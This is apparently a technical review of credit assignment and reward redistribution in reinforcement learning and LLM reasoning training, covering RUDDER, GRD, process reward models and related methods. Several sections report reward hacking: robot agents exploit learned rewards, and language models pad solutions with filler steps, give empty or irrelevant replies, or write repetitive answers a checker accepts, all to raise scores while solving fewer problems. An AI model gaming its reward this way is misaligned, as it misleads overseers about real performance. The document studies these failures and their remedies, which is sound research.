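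The published results do not establish whether agents exploited errors in the redistributed reward, because they omit how much of that reward each agent collected. In Demon Attack, Enduro and Zaxxon, RUDDER had the higher average score over training but the lower score at the end. This could happen if an agent first benefited from the redistributed reward and later exploited its errors, or if it learned quickly and then stopped improving for some other reason.

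In the artificial tasks, by contrast, the true causes are known. In The Choice, for example, the agent chooses between two branches of a tree and then moves through the chosen branch at random, collecting a share of the final reward at every node. RUDDER learned the better branch faster than the other methods at every delay tested, with 100 trials per delay, so it can cope with a lot of irrelevant variation in the return. But the random moves could not mislead it as the button does, because nothing in the agent's behavior links them to the better choice.

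### Unrelated rewards during the delay

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) studied Key-to-Door, a task with more tempting distractions. The agent first spends 15 steps in a room with a key, which gives no reward. It then spends 60 steps in a second room, where each apple it collects gives a reward of 1. In the last room, it can open a door for a reward of 5, but only if it has the key. For an ordinary agent, the apples add noise that makes the key's value hard to learn.

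Their method predicts the reward at each step from all the earlier states in the episode:

predicted reward at step t = g(s_t) × [c(s_1) + … + c(s_(t−1))] + b(s_t)

The function c gives the contribution of an earlier state to a later reward. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and determines when those contributions count, while b covers whatever the current state predicts by itself. The agent then trains on

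α·c(s_t) + β·r_t

where r_t is the task's own reward and α and β are fixed weights. Unlike RUDDER, the method decomposes the reward of each step instead of the whole return. It also adds the credit c(s_t) without subtracting it later, so return equivalence does not hold.

Raposo and colleagues trained four agents with these synthetic returns and four without. All eight learned to collect all the apples, but only the agents with synthetic returns learned to open the door consistently. In three example episodes, the credit rose sharply when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero at the apples and the door. An agent with synthetic returns also learned to take the yellow key in a version with two keys, where the yellow key led to a penalty of 1, the red key to a penalty of 2, and leaving the door closed to a penalty of 5.

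These results show correct credit and better learning in a task where the distraction is large but not confounded with the door's reward. Apples give the same reward whether or not the agent has the key, and once it collects all of them in every episode, they can't help predict whether the door will give a reward. A useless button that the agent usually pressed after taking the key would have been a harder test, because pressing it would also predict the door's reward. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, nothing in the method determines which of them gets the credit.

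They also note that the method assumes earlier states contribute to a single later state, and they expect it to do worse when many later rewards depend on the past. It does not account for how often a predicted state occurs. Because the gate g multiplies the contributions c, c is not guaranteed to converge to its intended meaning. For example, halving g and doubling c leaves the prediction unchanged.

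Their experiment on Atari Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end, gave the agent more opportunity to exploit the learned credit. The method worked best there with β set to zero, so the agent trained only on the model's credit and ignored the game's own reward. Training this way can evidently still raise the true score, since the best runs reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the previous record holder.

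The published Skiing curves show only the four best runs for each agent. Raposo and colleagues report that results varied substantially between runs and depended strongly on the settings. Any agent that exploited the credit would most likely be in one of the poor runs, and comparing its synthetic returns with its game score would reveal the exploitation.

### Later comparisons of return decomposition

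Much of a robot's state may have nothing to do with its reward. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Reward*, argue that such irrelevant features make return decomposition harder to train and its credit more ambiguous. In their method, LaRe, a language model reads a description of the task and writes a program that reduces each state and action to a few relevant quantities. A network then assigns rewards to those quantities by the usual least-squares fit to the return. (Generative Return Decomposition, which also has results on simulated robots, uses a causal method to filter the features.)

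On simulated robots, Qu and colleagues included an agent trained on the true reward of every step. This comparison is useful because an agent misled by its learned reward should end up with a lower true return. On some tasks, agents trained with LaRe did better than the agent trained on true step rewards. This is possible because true step rewards are not ideal credit either. For example, a stumble may not lower the true reward until the robot falls many steps later, but a learned reward could penalize the stumble itself.

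This result is evidence against serious exploitation on those tasks during the training period. It doesn't show what would happen if the agent kept optimizing a fixed reward model, because LaRe updates its model after every new episode, which can correct the model's errors.

LaRe did less well with long delays in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, moved all the rewards for technological achievements to the end of the episode and compared LaRe with their own method. In their method, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the episode, selects earlier events as explanations of the result and gives each a weight. An algorithm then divides the reward among those events in proportion to the weights, so the total stays the same.

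With episodes of up to 150 steps, the two methods earned similar returns. With up to 1,000 steps, Corcoll and colleagues' method earned about twice LaRe's return. PPO alone stayed near the level of random play. LaRe therefore recovered some of the delayed credit but learned less than it could have. The gap might be due to wrong credit, missed credit or the prior knowledge in Corcoll and colleagues' method, since a language model probably encodes the fact that making a pickaxe requires wood before the first episode.

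Corcoll and colleagues also used WordCraft, where an agent combines items to create new ones and some of the available items are distractors. Their method again did better than PPO and LaRe. But the difficulty levels differed in both the number of distractors and the length of the required recipe, so comparing them cannot show how much harm the distractors did.

In Selvakumar's watch-repair task, the agent sees a watch's brand and decides whether to repair it. Over the next 50 steps, two counters rise at random, regardless of the decision, and each rise reduces the profit from a repaired watch. With the published settings, repairing gains 3.5 on average for two brands and loses 1.5 on average for the other two. The more expensive counter alone gives the profit a standard deviation of about 10.8, so the effect of the decision is easy to miss in any one episode.

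RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to make 95% of its decisions correctly, compared with 1,532 for Selvakumar's alternative. The alternative tests which parts of the state the agent's action affects and ignores the parts that change at random. Both methods reached the target in all 20 runs, so the result shows slower learning but no lasting harm.

Wrong credit can't explain all of the difference, because the alternative also tries both actions at least 60 times at each decision it identifies. The counters are luck rather than distractors, because they affect the profit. Li and colleagues' SkillLuck comparison is also about luck. Like the apples in Key-to-Door, the counters add noise to the return without being tied to the right decision, so the task does not test for confounding.

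### Exploiting rewards learned from comparisons

The closest clear case of exploitation is in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien and colleagues. Their reward model never sees a return. It sees pairs of episodes with a label for the better one, and it learns step rewards whose sums make those labels probable. If the sums for episodes A and B are r(A) and r(B), the model's probability that B is better is

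exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Tien and colleagues generated the labels from a known true reward, using 52,326 pairs for each of three robot tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm must move its tip to a target. In the other two tasks, a robot must feed a person or scratch an itch on the person's arm. On new pairs of episodes, the reward models picked the better one 93–98% of the time. Tien and colleagues then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both by both measures:

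| Task | Agent trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| feeding | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| feeding | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| scratching | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| scratching | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the successful agents did, but performed worse at the task itself. Poor training therefore can't explain their failures, which came from maximizing the learned reward.

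The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. In the training episodes, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the model learned to give a small positive reward for speed. The agent then moved far faster than any arm in those episodes. For example, a reward of 0.1 per unit of speed adds 0.1 at a speed of 1 but 5 at a speed of 50, which could outweigh the rest of the reward.

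When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors (features, including joint speed, that had no effect on the true reward), performance on Reacher improved drastically. As they added the distractors back one at a time, performance fell almost in proportion to the number added. This is strong evidence that distractors contributed to the exploitation, because the experimenters changed them directly instead of only inspecting the learned reward.

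However, removing distractors did not solve the feeding task, because the main error involved a relevant feature, the spoon's signed distance from the person's mouth. In most training episodes the spoon approached from the front, where a smaller value meant that it was closer. The model learned to reward smaller values even below zero, so the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, which even a perfect list of relevant features would not have prevented.

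Missing information also caused failures. When the feeding model could not observe the food, the agent brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled its contents, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time, so the observations were enough to act well but not to learn the reward.

Reward models with higher validation accuracy did not always produce better agents. In Tien and colleagues' experiments with imperfect labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. The agents moved into situations that the validation data did not cover. When the researchers penalized agents for leaving familiar situations, the agents performed even worse.

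In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) planted misleading features. In some of their grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. Good episodes end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water is a sign of success. But the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. The standard method sometimes learned to reward the calm water instead of the goal, and agents trained on that reward earned low true returns.

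Across five runs of a task with lava in the agent's path, the standard method's average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread was large because some runs found the right goal and others did not. Chen and colleagues' method, which selects the most informative comparisons and puts the episodes in a full ranking, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. Its choice of comparisons serves the same purpose as Efroni and colleagues' exploration bonus, which favored episodes that separate the key from the button.

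A reward model can also learn the wrong cause even when no agent exploits the error. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a large box. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, a model can fit all the labels by color alone. It will favor the small box when the colors are swapped. The researchers ran such swaps with simulated robot arms and found that adding a short reason to each label, such as "because it picks up the large box", made the learned reward more accurate. These swaps test for wrong credit because they measure how the model ranks episodes before any agent trains on its reward.

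These experiments use comparisons, which show only which episode is better, while redistribution uses returns, which also show by how much. But in both cases, the data constrain the step rewards only through their sums over an episode. The results of Tien and colleagues therefore apply most directly to return decomposition without compensation, especially if the reward model stays fixed while the agent trains. The Reacher agent had a higher total reward but a lower true return, which could not happen with exact compensation.

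Experimenters could measure whether a fixed redistribution model would fail in the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a suitable design for a different kind of learned reward. After correcting a faulty reward function, the experimenters train a new agent on it from scratch, continue well beyond the number of steps used during the correction, and track the true return throughout. The redistribution experiments above do not include this test, because they either keep updating the model, as LaRe does, or report only the true score, as RUDDER's Atari results do.

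## Does the same error appear when language models are trained with step-by-step credit?

Yes, models that score reasoning steps often give high scores to flawed or useless steps, and language models trained on those scores have learned to get high scores while solving fewer problems. This evidence is more direct than the evidence from games and robots because several experiments recorded both step scores and final-answer accuracy during training.

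### How one final mark becomes credit for each step

The usual starting point is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does not tell steps apart. The language model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each answer a mark, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every token in an answer then gets the same advantage:

(mark − average mark of the group) / standard deviation of the group's marks

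If two of eight answers are right, every token in those two gets a credit of +1.73 and every token in the other six gets −0.58. A mistake in a right answer therefore gets the same credit as the step that corrects it.

One way to credit steps separately is to sample continuations. The trainer stops a solution after a step, has the model finish it several times from there, and calculates the share of final answers that are right. This share estimates the expected mark, and its change from one step to the next is the step's credit. VinePPO does this after every step. The environment adds no randomness of its own, because the next state is the old text plus the new tokens. The drawback is that generating so many extra solutions takes a lot of computation.

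A process reward model avoids that cost during training by predicting a score for each step. But it first needs labeled steps to learn from, and human labels are expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) notes that the most widely used human-labeled dataset took 800,000 step labels to cover 12,000 problems. Many developers therefore get labels from sampled continuations or from another language model used as a judge.

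The third approach redistributes the score of a model that was trained to judge whole answers, using either score differences (*RED*) or attention weights (Chan and colleagues). RED's token rewards add up to the answer's full score minus a constant for the prompt, and RED then mixes them with the original reward for the whole answer. Neither method corrects the underlying model, so if that model gives higher scores to confident phrasing, the tokens that sound confident will get credit.

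### Why flawed steps score well

Suppose a language model has a 50% chance of solving a problem and writes the four steps below. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a common rule that labels a step correct if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer.

| Step | Chance of a right answer afterward | Change | Chance of the label "correct" |
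|---|---|---|---|
| sets up the right equation | 80% | +0.3 | almost 100% |
| makes a sign error | 20% | −0.6 | 83% |
| finds and fixes the error | 90% | +0.7 | almost 100% |
| states the right answer | 100% | +0.1 | 100% |

If the goal is a correct final answer, the changes assign credit correctly, because they penalize the sign error and reward the repair. But a process reward model trained on the labels would usually learn to score the sign error as a good step, because the language model can still recover from it or guess the answer.

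The rule also labels some sound steps "incorrect" on hard problems. If the model has only a 5% chance of finishing correctly after a sound step, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time and the step gets the wrong label. A stricter rule would reject more flawed steps but also more sound ones. When Zhang and colleagues raised the required number of successes, performance got worse.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a confusion between two quantities. A process reward model is supposed to judge whether a step is correct, while sampled continuations measure how likely the model is to succeed from there. They compared three sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter model on each:

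| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding errors (F1) | Choosing among eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The F1 column comes from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if any. F1 is high only if a model locates the errors in flawed solutions and accepts the sound ones. On the hardest of the four problem groups, the model trained on continuations located 12.1% of the errors and accepted 54.4% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on human labels located 29.8% and accepted 86.3%. The continuation labels did best on grade-school problems, as one would expect if they fail mainly where the solver is unreliable.

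The last column reverses the ranking, although the differences are small. In that test, the process reward model picks one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counts. Taking the most common answer did better than all three models, at 66.2%. A model that predicts success can do well on this test without recognizing bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested models on flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Averaged over the four groups of problems, a model trained on an older set of continuation labels caught the error in 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

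They also found a pattern that resembles explaining away. In four published process reward models, more than 40% of the selected solutions had their lowest score at the last step, which usually contains the answer. Like the late predictor in the ten-step example, these models seem to rely heavily on the step that reveals the outcome.

Showing a judge the reference answer can cause the same error. Rahman and colleagues report that a judge that saw the reference answer tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound steps when the final answer was wrong. Taking a majority vote over 16 independent checks of each step, made without the reference answer, produced better training labels. The model trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for the answer-guided labels.

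As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. This filter discarded about 60% of the data, but a model trained on the rest was about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger collection filtered the same way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and caught 53.9% of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

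### How language models exploit step scores

A wrong score matters more once a language model trains on it, because the model can then produce whatever scores well. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. A right answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned up to 1 more from a process reward model.

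The language model learned to write more and more steps, many of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the five real steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98 and the filler steps shown scored 0.12 to 0.20, but the total score reached 146. At 0.15 each, 34 filler steps earn more reward than a right answer. This is the same exploit as pressing the useless button repeatedly under a fitted reward without compensation.

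Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

Clipping prevents extra steps from increasing the reward, but each step can still reduce it, so training slightly favors writing fewer steps.

Their other remedy, differencing, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the mark for the final answer. If the scores before the last step are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Leaving out the final mark, the rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score, so filler steps added later cannot raise the credit of earlier steps.

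This is not RUDDER's redistribution, which pays the current prediction minus the previous one. Under Gao and colleagues' version, the total is the mark for the answer plus the first step's score, so return equivalence does not hold. The possible gain from a misleading first step is at most 1, however, compared with 5 for a right answer. The results on the MATH benchmark of competition problems were:

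| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (before training) | 24.90% |
| final answer only | 30.58% |
| final answer and raw step scores, after the first of five rounds | 11.16% |
| final answer and clipped scores | 30.30% |
| final answer and differenced scores | 30.68% |
| final answer and scores with both remedies | 31.44% |

Rewarding the model with raw step scores left it much worse than it was before training. The remedies prevented this, but even combined they did less than one percentage point better than rewarding only the final answer.

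Averaging the step scores instead of adding them still leaves an incentive to pad. One of the rewards that Rahman and colleagues define gives 40% of its weight to the share of steps judged correct. A four-step solution with one wrong step gets 0.30 from this part. Adding six trivial correct steps raises it to 0.36, even though the wrong step remains.

### Sum or minimum?

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main problem is adding up the scores. Their alternative judges a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get zero. (In practice they use a smooth approximation, in which low scores get exponentially more weight.) Suppose a solution has three planning steps, a wrong calculation and an answer:

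| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Minimum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| restates the problem | 0.9 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| names a method | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| outlines the solution | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| calculates wrongly | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| states an answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives the planning steps the most credit even though the solution fails. Using the minimum instead prevents this, and an extra step can't raise the total because it can't raise the minimum. The minimum still assigns some credit wrongly, since the sound planning steps get the same penalty as the wrong calculation. Cheng and colleagues defend this by arguing that the earlier steps led the model to the bad one.

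Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with both the sum and minimum forms of credit, using a process reward model trained on human labels. With the sum form, training collapsed at step 25, as the model learned to write plans and leave the problem unsolved. By step 80, its average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum form, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training with rewards based on final answers.

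The minimum form only delayed the exploitation. At training step 270, the step scores rose while the share of right answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening cannot take into account that no solution follows. The minimum adds to the problem because the safest way to avoid a low score is to leave out every step that might get one.

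Adding reference answers for only a tenth of the problems prevented this and gave the best average, 53.3%. But a single benchmark, AMC23, accounted for 4.5 points of the 5-point gain over final answers alone, so the result is weaker than it looks. On two other base models, the combination gained 3.8 and 2.7 points.

### Better step scores do not prevent exploitation

A process reward model that finds errors more reliably can still give high scores to a language model that gets most problems wrong. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the improved model that Zhang and colleagues had released, and process reward models from another developer, Skywork. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only the step scores as reward. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy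 remained below 4%.

These wrong solutions scored nearly as high as any correct solution could have, so the step scores provided almost no training signal for improvement. Low accuracy alone would prove little, since such a small model might fail on AIME problems under any reward.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the increase in reward to style rather than better reasoning. The kind of exploit depended on the process reward model. With Skywork's, for which they used the last step's score, the language model wrote elaborate but flawed arguments. With Qwen's, for which they used the lowest step score, it wrote as little as possible, much like the empty replies that Cheng and colleagues saw. How they combined the step scores may explain part of this difference, but the process reward models were also trained differently.

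They also looked for wrong credit before any training, by changing the text and measuring how much the score changed. Rewording a solution changed the scores by less than 0.1, as it should. When they paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's hardly moved, so Qwen's score barely depends on whether the steps help to answer the question.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the same weakness, in which the scorer gives too much credit to plausible but incorrect steps. It recommends training the scorer to rank correct continuations above convincing wrong ones, because a scorer with high average accuracy can still make the errors that a language model will exploit.

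Limiting when the scores apply may not be enough either. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used step scores only for problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, since plain GRPO learns nothing from them. Training with scores from a process reward model, itself trained on labeled steps, left the language model less accurate than it was before. Three other scoring methods did worse than plain GRPO on average, and only the paper's own method did substantially better.

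### Redistributing credit by segment

Several methods from 2026 keep the final reward and change only how it is divided. RREDCoT, by Ielanskyi and colleagues, first splits the reasoning at markers such as line breaks. It then merges neighboring pieces where the model was least uncertain about what to write next, until the desired number of segments remains. It credits each segment with the change in the probability of a reference answer and a reference solution. Finally, it converts these credits into shares and multiplies the advantage of the whole answer by each segment's share.

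The method's main weakness is that it scores steps only against the reference solutions it is given. If a problem has an algebraic and a geometric solution and the reference is algebraic, a sound geometric step can make the reference text less likely and lose credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates "could even be nonsensical" when a problem has several very different solutions, but they expect such cases to be rare in mathematics.

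The method turns the credits into shares, which must add up to 1 for return equivalence. In the main experiment, it divides each credit by the sum of their absolute values, so credits of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4 become 0.50, −0.17 and 0.33, which add up to 0.67. It then multiplies the shares by the advantage, which is negative for a wrong answer. Under the published formula, a segment that made the reference less likely would therefore get positive credit in a wrong answer, unless the software handles such answers separately. A smaller experiment used shares that were always positive and added up to 1, but these can't penalize a harmful segment in a right answer.

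On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RREDCoT beat GRPO on four of five tests. It scored 90.8% to GRPO's 85.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difference of 14 out of 240 attempts, but 58.3% to GRPO's 60.0% on the 2025 AIME. It needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. These experiments test whether redistribution helps overall. To test for spurious credit, one could insert a useless segment that often accompanies right answers and measure its share of the credit.

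### Sampling where it matters

In *ProbePO*, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) introduce a method of the same name that samples continuations at only a few step boundaries, those after which the model is most uncertain about the next token. In one set of experiments, the method used 40 continuations for each group of answers, eight at each of five boundaries.

An estimate from eight continuations can have a standard error as large as 0.18, so the difference between two independent estimates can have a standard error of 0.25. A useless step could easily get that much credit by chance. ProbePO therefore pulls each estimate towards the group's average mark. In one published example, the sampled share has a weight of two-thirds and the group's average has a weight of one-third.

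Suppose half of a group's answers are right, and one right answer consists of a detour, a recovery and a conclusion of equal length. Of eight continuations, two succeed after the detour and seven after the recovery. With those weights, the estimated chances are 33% and 75%. ProbePO divides the changes by the group's standard deviation, subtracts their average over the answer's tokens, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage:

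| Segment | Change in estimated chance | GRPO | ProbePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| detour | −0.17 | +1 | +0.33 |
| recovery | +0.42 | +1 | +1.50 |
| conclusion | +0.25 | +1 | +1.17 |

The average credit over the tokens is still 1, as the method guarantees. The detour gets less credit than before, but its credit is still positive even though it made a right answer less likely. The correction's strength is set to 1 in this example, and a value above 1.5 would make the detour's credit negative. Preserving GRPO's average limits the damage from noisy estimates, but it can also preserve some of GRPO's wrong credit.

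Hu and colleagues compared ProbePO with GRPO on three models and six mathematics benchmarks. ProbePO was better in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.7 to 2.9 points per model. It also beat VinePPO on one of the models, with 76% less training time.

In two tests that concern the credit more directly, sampling at random positions instead of uncertain ones lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points, and using the raw estimates lowered it by 1.2. The researchers also measured how much the choice of the next token at each boundary changed the chance of success. This correlated with the model's uncertainty at only about 0.27, so the method still misses many boundaries where the choice is decisive.

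### Credit for turns in a conversation

The result of a conversation, unlike that of a solution written alone, depends partly on luck because another speaker's replies affect it. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must agree on a plan with a partner who has private information. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a presentation. If Maya can attend, she should present and Leo should check a slide; otherwise, Leo should present.

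Their method, PaCPO, runs both versions of the scenario. After each turn, it asks the agent which plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and a program checks that plan against both versions. The turn's potential is 0.25 if the plan fits its own version. It rises by another 0.10 if, once the private fact is known, the plan from the other version would not fit. Each turn is credited with the change in potential, and the potential returns to zero at the end, so the total for the conversation stays the same.

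Suppose Leo first assumes that Maya will present and learns the truth at the second turn. If the conversation ends in full success at the third, the rewards are:

| Turn | Maya can attend | Maya can't attend |
|---|---|---|
| Leo guesses | 0.25 | 0 |
| Maya tells him | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| they agree on the right plan | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The first 0.25 is luck, because the same guess earns nothing in the other version. Leo's second turn can also be lucky, since Maya might have told him without being asked. Both errors resemble the credit for a coin toss, and they affect single turns but not the total.

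Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on 240 tasks. A conversation succeeded if the final plan met both people's conditions and the conversation supported it. The success rate was 20.4% before training, 25.0% after training with the reward at the end, and 28.3% after training with PaCPO.

They also ran a control that shuffled the credit among the turns. If the position of the credit matters, shuffling should remove the benefit. Success fell to 26.3%, as expected, but the difference is only 5 tasks out of 240 and could easily be chance. Shuffled credit also did no worse than leaving the reward at the end.

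### When the final mark is wrong

Some failures that look like bad credit assignment come from the final score. If the credit given to the steps adds up exactly to that score, any mistake in the score carries over into the credit. For example, when a checker looks only at the answer, a solution with two errors that cancel out gets full marks, and even perfect credit assignment will reward the step that happened to cancel the first error. Training for sound reasoning as well as right answers therefore requires changing how solutions are scored.

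Cheng and colleagues saw a sudden collapse of this kind in one run with Qwen2.5-7B. At step 361, the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and by step 365 rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. A filter that scored such answers zero did not help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the filter missed.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a slower failure. The overall reward favored behavior that looked like good work, such as answers that appeared well supported and neatly formatted. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on new questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum answer length did not help. Dividing the overall reward differently among the steps would have left the same incentive in place.

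Ratings of conversations can mislead in a similar way. Across thirteen language models, Kang and colleagues found that of the conversations a language-model judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for reaching the goal, 36% failed their stricter test. That test is also imperfect, because part of it depends on a judge whose decisions agreed with human annotators in 82% of cases.

A process reward model can improve results without assigning credit to individual steps. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a process reward model and reached 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when a checker compared answers with the reference. The process reward model checked every step, but it then gave the whole solution a single score of 0 or 1, and every token received the same advantage. The improvement therefore came from a change in how whole solutions were scored.

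## Does learning which variables cause the reward prevent the error?

Learning which variables cause the reward can keep irrelevant variables from receiving credit. This works only if the data include the real cause and vary enough to separate it from variables that are correlated with it. Even a correct list of causes does not determine how much credit each one deserves or at which step.

### Generative Return Decomposition

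*Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), the best-known method of this kind. GRD treats the state and the action as lists of separate variables, such as joint angles, speeds and motor forces, and connects them in a causal graph. Arrows run from the variables at each step to the state variables at the next step and to a hidden reward for the current step. The hidden rewards add up to the return, which is the only reward the method receives.

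A causal mask is a set of on-off switches, one for each possible arrow. GRD multiplies every variable by its switch before using it:

r_t = g(state switches × s_t, action switches × a_t) + noise

A variable whose switch is off can't affect the predicted reward. GRD learns a probability for each switch and uses it to sample whether the switch is on or off during training. When it computes rewards for the agent, it turns on every switch whose probability is at least one half.

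Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

- The reward loss is the squared error of ordinary least-squares decomposition.
- The dynamics loss measures how badly the model predicts each state variable at the next step.
- The sparsity loss adds up the logarithms of the switches' probabilities, with separate weights for five groups of arrows, so training lowers it by turning switches off.

GRD's dynamics loss trains only the arrows between states and from actions to states. The arrows into the reward depend only on the fit to the returns and the sparsity loss. GRD therefore assigns credit by least-squares decomposition with variable selection built in.

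GRD also uses the graph to limit the policy's input to a compact state, which contains the variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables. The printed formula for the compact state, however, goes back only one step from the direct causes. If a robot's battery affects its motor, the motor affects its speed, and only speed earns reward, the formula includes the speed and the motor but omits the battery.

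### What a mask does to the key and the button

Pressing the button costs 1, so it is a real cause of the return, and the correct mask leaves both switches on. The credit then depends on the regression, which gives 10 and −1 for the hundred recorded episodes. To see the effect of sparsity, suppose that each switch left on adds a fixed penalty to the average squared error (a simplification of GRD's loss):

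| Penalty per switch | Switches left on | Credit for the key | Credit for the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.09 | both | 10 | −1 |
| 0.09 to 21.16 | key only | 9.2 | 0 |
| above 21.16 | neither | 0 | 0 |

Over a wide range of penalties, the mask keeps the important cause and drops the minor one. The button then no longer receives the spurious credit of 7 that a model without the key gave it, but the agent also no longer learns that pressing the button is harmful.

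Sparsity is riskier if the agent always does both acts or neither. Crediting the whole 9 to either act then fits every return with only one switch, so the penalty favors giving one act all the credit, and the data can't determine which.

The mask also fails when the real cause is missing from the inputs. In the version with a lamp and no key, the designers left the lamp out of the inputs. The button then gets a credit of 7, and its switch stays on for any penalty below 12.25. If pressing the button did not lower the reward, it would have no effect at all, but its credit would be 8. Its switch would then stay on for any penalty below 16, and the learned graph would contain an arrow from the button to the reward.

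### What the identifiability result guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that the masks, the reward function and the hidden step rewards are identifiable from the observed data. Their assumptions matter a great deal:

- Nothing outside the recorded variables influences both an action or state variable and the reward. This is the assumption of no hidden confounders, and leaving out the lamp violates it.
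- The recorded state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.
- The arrows and functions stay the same throughout, and variables don't affect each other within a step.
- The noise is independent and simply adds to each value.
- Variables are statistically independent only where the graph implies it (the faithfulness assumption).

The last assumption, faithfulness, rules out an agent that always does both acts or neither. For that agent, knowing about the button adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the key, even though the true graph has an arrow from the button to the reward. An agent with a fixed routine can easily violate this assumption.

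The proof has a gap. Its central step writes the reward as a weighted sum of known functions and solves for the weights with the same regularized regression formula that Efroni and colleagues use. The added λ ensures that the formula always gives a single answer, but that answer may not be the true one, as when the formula gave about 4.5 to each of the two acts that always go together.

Potential shaping creates another ambiguity, as with the worthless pebble. The sparsity loss helps in that case, because a mask that excludes the pebble fits just as well, but it can't help when the variables matter. For example, a model may have the same switches on and give the same returns whether it assigns the reward of 10 when the agent takes the key or when the key opens the door.

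GRD is designed to recover the reward that each step generates in the environment, but even perfect recovery would not always remove the delay between an action and the reward it makes possible. If the door generates the reward of 10, the correct solution assigns all 10 to the door and nothing to taking the key, so the agent still faces the delay between the two. GRD is therefore better suited to tasks where every step earns something but the agent observes only the total than to tasks where an early action makes a later reward possible.

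### Tests on simulated robots

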